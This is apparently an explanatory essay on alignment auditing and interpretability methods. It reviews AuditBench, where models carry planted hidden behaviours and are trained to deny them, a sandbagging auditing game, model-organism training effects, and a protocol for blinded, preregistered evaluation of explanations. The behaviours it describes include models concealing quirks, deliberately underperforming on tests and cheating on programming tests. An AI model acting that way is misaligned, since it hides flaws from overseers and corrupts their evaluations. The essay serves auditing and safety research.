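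The models cover 14 behaviors, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behavior, two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behavior. They used a different method for each model in a pair to train it not to admit to the behavior.

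The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times in each configuration and finished each run with up to ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess matched the planted behavior.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
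| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's reply. None of these techniques requires access to the model's internals. The helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the techniques added nothing without it.

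Five of the tools read or changed activations. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three to four points. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in some individual cases. For one model that argued against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features concerned AI governance and regulation, and 14 of 16 with activation oracles.

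A low score may reflect how researchers built a tool rather than the idea behind it. Honesty steering adds a pattern to the model's activations meant to make it answer more honestly. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a reworked version that found 83 to 91 percent of the behaviors in models trained on documents, compared with 35 to 39 percent for AuditBench's version. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports 59 percent across the benchmark for an add-on that trains models to describe their own learned behaviors. The next-best method in that comparison reached 53 percent, which doesn't match the table, where text completion reached 58.0 percent, so the adapter has not clearly beaten text completion.

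### Good evidence that didn't help

Some tools produced accurate evidence about a behavior but didn't help the investigator find the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It may result partly from how they identified good evidence.

In one of their checks, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a description of the planted behavior and showed it a tool's outputs one at a time, asking whether each would help an auditor who didn't know the behavior. Fischhoff gave his students a similar task. He asked those who knew an outcome to guess the estimates of those who didn't, and their guesses were too high. Claude's instructions did tell it to reject vague clues and clues that a busy auditor would miss, but it is unclear how far language models share the human bias or whether such instructions correct it.

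Even an unbiased judge has an advantage if they know the answer. Suppose a tool's output points to 40 topics, one of which is right. The judge spots the right topic and rates the output as useful. An investigator who doesn't know the answer, has time to test only ten topics and has no way to rank them has a one-in-four chance of testing the right one.

Honesty steering shows how knowing the planted behavior can mislead the people who build a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the steering strength by checking how often a judge who knew the behavior found the steered answers revealing, while keeping the text coherent. But steered models often produced false confessions. Someone who knew the behavior could pick out the true ones, but the investigator, who didn't know it, followed up false ones and did worse than with no tool.

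In another check, a model saw all of a tool's outputs and had to name the behavior without being told the answer. This is a better test of whether the evidence is sufficient, but it leaves out much of an investigator's work, such as deciding when to use the tool and what to try next.

Those decisions account for some of the gap. The investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target model only about a third as often as it did without them. At other times it drew the wrong conclusion from the right clue. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which seems an obvious clue in retrospect, but the investigator responded with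 generic questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model now available, and a more capable one might do better.

### Benign models and false alarms

Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior, and the investigator knows this. The investigator can also make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the benchmark can't show how often a tool would make a harmless model look suspicious.

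An auditing game needs benign models to measure how often auditors accuse a model wrongly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included them in a game about models that hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. The blue team received five models, two of which did this. The red team had given the other three harmless oddities as distractions. In the first phase, which allowed 160 person-hours, the blue team caught one of the two underperforming models but also accused all three benign ones. Without the benign models, the game would have shown a detection rate of 50 percent and no false accusations.

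Some other techniques looked promising when Taylor and colleagues tried them after the game. The researchers warn that this isn't strong evidence that the blue team could have won, because a team with limited time can't try every method and setting.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 audit at Anthropic with a similar design. The auditor examined three models that the researchers had trained to misbehave and two benign ones, and estimated the probability that each had been trained to misbehave. An auditor who suspected every model would have given the benign ones high probabilities too. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, so the auditor could not identify the other three by general oddness alone.

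Two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly accuses 30 percent of benign models would clear both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

### The training method changes the result

The way researchers plant a behavior affects how easily tools can find it. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2 percent for the hardest. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

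Some of these differences could arise because one training method plants a stronger behavior than another. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

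How easily a quirk could be detected still depended heavily on the training method, and which methods made detection easiest varied with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed the quirk into a model's normal training data, which is closer to how an accidental flaw might arise, it was often among the hardest to find. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3 percent of the time in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. A ranking of tools based on one training method may therefore not hold for another.

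Szablewski and colleagues also scored some tools blind and others not. For activation oracles, a language model that hadn't been told the quirk proposed one, and a separate judge checked the proposal. For the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely, a judge that had been told the quirk looked for relevant words directly. To estimate how often matches occur by accident, they had the judge for one quirk score models with a different quirk. Accidental matches were very rare for the oracles, but the logit lens often scored no better on models with the right quirk than on models with a different one. The two measures differ in other ways, but this control is worth copying wherever a judge is given the answer.

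Planting a behavior can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reexamined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. They found a related pattern when they retrained 80 of the Pando models. These results suggest that clumsy training can make a tool look worse than it is. The more common concern, which Sheshadri and colleagues raise about their own benchmark, is that planted behaviors are unrealistically easy to find.

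Karvonen and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviors will also help them find natural ones. The designers of an auditing game also know that there is something to find. Marks and colleagues confirmed beforehand that their model could state the answer, and three of their teams had training data that described it explicitly, whereas a flaw that develops by accident may not be described in any document.

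Even the designers' answer key can be incomplete. After training the first AuditBench models, Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that an error in the data for one concealment method had caused models to end their answers with an invented user reply in about a fifth of the transcripts sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an investigator who reported this fault would have received no credit for it.

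## How to run a blinded evaluation of an explanation

Blinding means withholding information that could bias evaluators' judgment. That information is the planted behavior in an auditing game and the target model's output in an ordinary test of an explanation. Physicists have hidden results from themselves for decades, and medical researchers have measured the effect of not blinding assessors.

### Blinding in physics and medicine

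MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), in *Blind analysis*, urge other sciences to do what particle physicists often do, which is to finish and debug an analysis before seeing the result. One method, according to Edge's *Blind Analysis*, is to add a random offset to the number being measured. Suppose the accepted value of some quantity is 10.0 and a program secretly adds 3.7 to every measurement, so the physicists see 13.9. They can still check that data from different days agree, because the offset is the same each day, but they can't tell whether their result is close to 10.0. Once they have made every decision about the analysis, the program subtracts 3.7 and they report 10.2.

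Without the offset, people tend to look for mistakes when a result looks wrong and stop looking when it looks right. MacCoun and Perlmutter point to estimates of physical constants that drifted toward already published values. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call the evidence of such bias in past measurements at least circumstantial. An interpretability researcher does the same when they try explanations until one fits the known output and then stop.

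The evidence from medicine is firmer. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed, but only one set knew which patients had received the new treatment. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure with and without the treatment, was 36 percent more favorable to the treatment when based on the judgments of the assessors who knew (95 percent interval: 4 to 57 percent). A bias of that size would make a useless treatment seem to cut the failure rate from 50 to 39 percent.

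In a typical trial, the unblinded assessors agreed with their blinded colleagues on 78 percent of the patients, and changing the verdict on just 3 percent would have removed the bias. A reviewer of explanations could likewise judge nearly every case sensibly and still bias the overall result.

Not all the medical evidence agrees. Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials across 142 meta-analyses and found no evidence of an average difference. But separate trials differ in many ways besides blinding, whereas Hróbjartsson and colleagues mostly compared blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients. Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues (2025) repeated that more direct comparison and estimated the exaggeration at about 29 percent. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) reports exaggeration for subjective outcomes but a negligible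 effect in analyses that mixed subjective and objective outcomes. Judging an explanation is very subjective, so the larger estimates of exaggeration are probably the relevant ones.

### A protocol

A blinded test of an explanation needs at least a writer, a custodian who holds the outputs, and predictors who have seen neither the outputs nor the writer's notes. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* describes a similar division of roles in psychology, between a data manager who blinds the data and an analyst who designs the analysis.

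1. The writer studies a fixed set of discovery data, which can include inputs, outputs and activations, and writes the explanation. The writer also states at least one rival explanation, then freezes both texts.
2. The custodian collects new inputs, runs the target model on them many times each, and locks away the outputs.
3. A program selects the test items by a rule that the team wrote down beforehand.
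4. The program randomly assigns each predictor to receive real explanations, shuffled explanations or none.
5. Predictors record a probability for each output. They also rate the explanation, before seeing any outputs.
6. The custodian releases the outputs once. An analyst scores the predictions with code already tested on invented data.
7. The team publishes every result, including failed predictions and excluded items.

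In the first step, the writer should also record how many explanations they tried, since one picked from a large pool has a lower prior probability of being correct.

Selecting the items is the hardest step to blind. If the inputs are all ordinary, people may succeed by solving the task themselves, so the test needs inputs on which the model errs. It also needs inputs for which the rival explanations lead to different predictions. For example, the tokenization and formatting explanations both fit Llama's known error in comparing 9.8 and 9.11, so that item can't show which is right. Their predictions differ for 8.12 and 8.7 in a plain format.

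The custodian can choose difficult items without favoring any explanation. For one batch, supporters of each explanation assign probabilities to the model's possible outputs on a large pool of inputs before anyone runs the model on them, and the program picks the inputs where those probabilities differ most. For a second batch, the custodian, who alone can see where the model errs, follows a fixed rule, such as taking equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and tells every group of predictors the same thing about the mix. A third batch, drawn at random, is worth scoring separately, because success on difficult items doesn't show how much an explanation helps with typical ones.

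Random assignment separates the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of practice. Each shuffled explanation should come from an item on a similar subject and be about the same length as the one it replaces, or predictors will notice that it is out of place. Shuffling does not catch every kind of leakage, so the analyst also needs to know how well someone can predict the output from the explanation alone.

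### Scoring the probabilities

Counting right and wrong answers ignores how sure people were. The Brier score takes it into account:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability a predictor gave to an output, and o is 1 if the output occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

If the output really occurs with probability q, the expected score for one prediction is

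(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so predictors do best by stating their honest estimate. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper. The second term comes from the model's randomness, which no explanation can remove. The analyst can estimate this term by running the model many times on each input.

Suppose outputs occur 55 percent of the time, but a reader impressed by an explanation gives each one a 95 percent probability. The reader's expected score is 0.16 + 0.2475, or about 0.41, far worse than the 0.25 they would get by ignoring the explanation and always answering 50 percent. A reader who correctly answered 55 percent would score 0.2475, only slightly better than 0.25, because the explanation is little help in predicting the outputs.

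The uplift is then the average score without an explanation minus the average score with one. If real and shuffled explanations improve the score equally, the benefit didn't come from content specific to each item.

### The missing experiment

This protocol tests an explanation, but it doesn't measure how much knowing the output inflates researchers' opinions of explanations. None of the studies covered so far measured that directly. Measuring it takes an experiment with four groups of interpretability researchers. Two groups see the target model's output and two don't. Within each pair, one group reads real explanations and the other reads shuffled ones. Before anyone reads the explanations, an editor removes any sentence that states the output, because the blinded groups could otherwise learn it there.

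For each item, the researchers would do three things:

- give the probability that the explanation belongs to this input, knowing that half of all the explanations in the experiment do;
- estimate what share of colleagues who hadn't seen the output would predict it correctly with this explanation;
- predict the output on an edited version of the input, which nobody has seen.

Higher ratings from the people who saw the output would not be enough to show bias. An output is legitimate evidence about which explanation belongs to which input, so real explanations ought to gain from it. But shuffled ones ought to lose. Half of the explanations are real, so well-calibrated researchers would give an average probability of 50 percent whether or not they had seen the outputs. These invented figures show the difference:

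| Explanation | Output hidden | Output shown, no bias | Output shown, inflated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| Shuffled | 45% | 35% | 60% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 65% |

In the last column, shuffled explanations gain as much as real ones. The researchers have become more approving but no better at telling real explanations from shuffled ones. Similarly, Cai and colleagues' language-model judges accepted answers more often when they came with explanations.

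The second task measures the curse of knowledge. The groups without the output also try to predict it, and their real success rate is compared with what the informed groups guessed it would be. If the real rate is 60 percent and the informed groups guessed 75 percent, they overestimated by 15 points. Some of that may be ordinary overconfidence, which can be estimated from the uninformed groups' guesses about their colleagues. The third task shows whether the higher ratings from people who saw the output come with better predictions. They don't if real explanations beat shuffled ones by no more in those groups than in the others.

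With a language model, experimenters can also avoid using false outcomes, which Fischhoff had to present to most of his students. A model may answer the same prompt "yes" in half of its runs and "no" in the other half. The experimenters could show some researchers a "yes" and others a "no", along with the same explanation. Both outputs would be real, and each would have a probability of 50 percent. If each group judged that the explanation had made its own output likely, at least one group would be wrong.

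If the ratings turn out not to depend on the output, hindsight would not be the main reason researchers overrate explanations, and hiding outputs from reviewers would do little good. Testing explanations on new inputs would still be necessary, because people find patterns convincing even when they have no output to explain.

### How many judgments are enough

Suppose predictors are right 60 percent of the time with real explanations and 50 percent with shuffled ones. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is

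n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. Detecting a difference between 55 and 50 percent takes about 1,560 judgments per group, while detecting one between 70 and 50 percent takes 91.

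A total of 385 judgments per group is enough only if they are independent, and judgments from the same person resemble each other. If each person makes m judgments with a correlation of r between them, the required total grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 20 judgments each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs 751 judgments from 38 people. Judgments of the same explanation also resemble each other, so a thousand people judging three explanations would establish little about explanations beyond those three.

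It is even harder to test whether seeing the output changes the advantage of real explanations over shuffled ones. This test compares two differences, which doubles the number of judgments needed in each group. Four groups of 76 would require about 300 interpretability researchers, which is probably unrealistic.

A shift in ratings would be easier to detect. Close replications of the classic hindsight experiments found effects of 0.40 and 0.60 standard deviations. If seeing the outputs changed researchers' average ratings by 0.40 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 98 people who saw them and 98 who didn't. For a change of 0.60, it would need about 44 in each group. A large conference could supply enough participants. A cheap pilot could use language models as raters, although their results might not carry over to people.

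### Interpretability studies that registered predictions

Preregistration means fixing predictions, measures and pass marks in a dated record before seeing the results. Two interpretability papers from 2026 used preregistration and reported their failures.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied a common error in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of an otherwise correct calculation. They used 1,000 cases to find the layers that write the sign and kept another 2,253 for testing. For each of five models, they saved six predictions in git, which keeps a history of changes to files, before measuring anything on that model's held-out cases. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed, five narrowly missed and one clearly failed. They had withdrawn the pass mark for the thirtieth before taking any measurements.

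The most informative predictions were about differences between models. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that removing the "minus" pattern from the activations would change the sign in at least 20 percent of Mistral-Small's errors on one task, but in no more than 10 percent of Phi-4's. It changed the sign in 46 of 80 errors (58 percent) in Mistral-Small and 6 of 145 (4 percent) in Phi-4. The sign appeared most consistently in the late layers of Phi-4, so someone who assumed that a behavior is easy to change once you find where it arises would have predicted the opposite.

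Four of the five near misses concerned Gemma. Agarwal and colleagues had committed to layers 55 and 58, and they scored that choice even though the held-out cases suggested that layers 58 and 60 mattered most. The clear failure was for Qwen, where they expected a certain separation between plus and minus cases at layers 75 and 78 but found it at layer 79. They read this as a sign that several layers do the same job. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

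The total of 23 is weaker evidence than it seems. One of the passes was for an experiment added later and labeled exploratory. The pass marks also varied. For the prediction that models settle the sign late, Mistral-Small needed only 40 percent of cases on one task, while Qwen needed 60 percent and got 61.2. Four of the five models also settled the sign late in simple subtractions that they nearly always got right, so many explanations would have predicted that result. A better scorecard would include a rival explanation's predictions for the same cases.

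Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained small language models and watched them learn a rule and then lose it. Given prompts such as "Sue cried because", one model correctly preferred "she" to "he" on 94 percent of test items early in training and on almost none by the end. The training data still supported the rule, but a general preference for "he" had overridden it. Of their registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored because a measurement or intervention had failed its validity check. They had also named conditions that would count heavily against their claims if met. Seven of these conditions applied, and two were met.

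The failed predictions changed what Li and Sreedhar could conclude. They correctly predicted that replacing the evidence for the rule with counterevidence would destroy it. They also predicted that adding evidence to a training set on which the rule had collapsed would restore it, but it didn't in any of three runs at any dose. Their main conclusion, that such rules are easier to destroy than to restore, therefore comes partly from a failed prediction. An ordinary paper would probably have presented this asymmetry as something the theory explained all along. Their theory's two ranking predictions about how much evidence a rule needs also failed, so their claim that the frequency of evidence determines a rule's survival is better supported as a broad pattern than as a formula.

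They then proposed that the added evidence had failed to restore the rule because a third of it arrived too late. They registered a test of this explanation before running any new models. Concentrating the evidence before the usual point of collapse still did not restore the rule in any of three runs. One model followed the rule while the extra evidence lasted but lost it afterward.

Li and Sreedhar also trained models for a later replication and have deliberately not looked at them. This goes further than preregistration, because results they haven't seen can't influence their analysis, even by accident.

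A public record lets readers find mistakes. According to the main text of the sign-error paper, Agarwal and colleagues chose Gemma's layers 58 and 60 using the discovery cases, but the appendix contradicts this. In *Natural Ungrokking*, the summary table implies 13 predictions for the main interventions, while the text gives 12. A git history is weaker evidence than a public registry because people can alter the dates on their own files, so researchers should also post the record somewhere they can't edit.

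### Assumptions and code

Researchers can follow a blinded protocol and still claim more than their evidence supports. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in every paper whether they are making a causal claim and how their evidence is supposed to establish it. Researchers should also list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions were false. For example, someone who copies activations between runs to test a circuit assumes that the copying doesn't activate a dormant route to the same output. Correct predictions don't remove the need for that assumption, because a variable that is only correlated with the output can also predict it well.

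Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in a wider set of 30 papers, but the two people who coded those papers worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details. Nobody can tell from an abstract whether a paper lacks a section, so the smaller audit is better evidence, though Lin and Liu chose its papers by hand. The proposal is reasonable however many papers already include such a section.

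The code needs checking as well as the argument. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads an interpretability project, runs its code and tests the findings on new cases. Across 30 projects, 20 of them produced by AI agents, it caught 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers found and reported 51 more. Its verdicts matched the humans' more than 80 percent of the time, but agreement fell to about 45 percent when it could not see the code or could not run it.

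One report gave a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full model's. When the agent reran the work, it got 0.72 and found that the original figure used only a subset of the examples. The new figure was better, but a reviewer could not have learned about the selection from the written report. The human reviewers were three of the paper's own authors, one per project, so the count of 51 extra problems is less certain than it looks. Many of the failures were also mundane, such as missing software packages.

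Checking the code and blinding the predictors catch different errors. If the researcher chose the explanation to fit a misleading result, rerunning the code can still reproduce that result perfectly.

### Objections

Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* reports that blind analyses are harder to design and slower to finish, and that scientists can resent studying fake data. Researchers in many fields skip blinding even where it would be easy. According to Nautilus' *The best way to reduce research bias is hiding in plain view*, Kardish and colleagues found that only about 13 percent of the experiments in ecology, evolution and behavior that were open to confirmation bias reported using blinding.

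Interpretability has an advantage here because new outputs from a model usually take little computation to produce. Li and Sreedhar's sealed runs took about 8 of the roughly 36 hours of processor time they spent on training. Staff time is the main expense, but a small test may need only two people. A colleague could write 50 new prompts and hide the outputs while the researcher predicts them. A test this small would detect only a large benefit from the explanation, but a researcher who can't beat 50 percent on a balanced set would have good reason to hold back the paper. The full protocol makes more sense for claims that other people will rely on, such as a statement in a safety report about why a model misbehaved.

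Only the test has to be blind, so researchers can explore the discovery data freely if they keep other data sealed for the test. This answers a second objection, that exploration can't be blind. mathbabe's *Debiasing techniques in science* (2015) raises it for data science, where analysts look at the data first and form a story from what they see. Interpretability often works the same way, and nobody could have investigated Llama's trouble with 9.11 without knowing about the error. Li and Sreedhar's timing test shows that even an idea prompted by a failed prediction can be tested fairly.

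Blind analysis may suit exploratory work better than strict preregistration. A program could shuffle the outputs among the inputs and give the analyst the scrambled set. The analyst could then find formatting problems, choose exclusions and revise the scoring without learning whether the explanation works. MacCoun and Perlmutter add that blinding exposes investigators to unexpected patterns, which can prompt new ideas as well as closer scrutiny.

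The last objection is that anyone who wants to know a model's output can run the model. That is true of most test items, and it makes the test possible. The test's purpose, like that of Karvonen and colleagues' test, is to learn how far to trust an explanation or tool in cases that nobody can check by running the model.

Easy access to a model makes it easier to cheat by trying the test inputs in private and registering the "prediction" afterward. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, address this for studies that use language models to label data. Researchers finalize their method on current models, register it along with a list of eligible model families, and run the decisive test on the first eligible model released afterward, so they can't have tried the test on that model before registering.

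Thomas and colleagues tried this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and they assumed the answer was none. Some prompts and settings made a model report a false effect, but in about 73 percent of those cases the effect disappeared with the next model. In their preregistered test, the false effect disappeared for six of the seven settings that had misled the previous model.

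This works for a general claim, such as that a certain tool improves prediction, but not for an explanation of one particular model, since the next model may behave differently. For an explanation like that, the custodian can write the test inputs after the researcher has frozen the explanation. The researcher can still run the model, but won't know which inputs the test will use.
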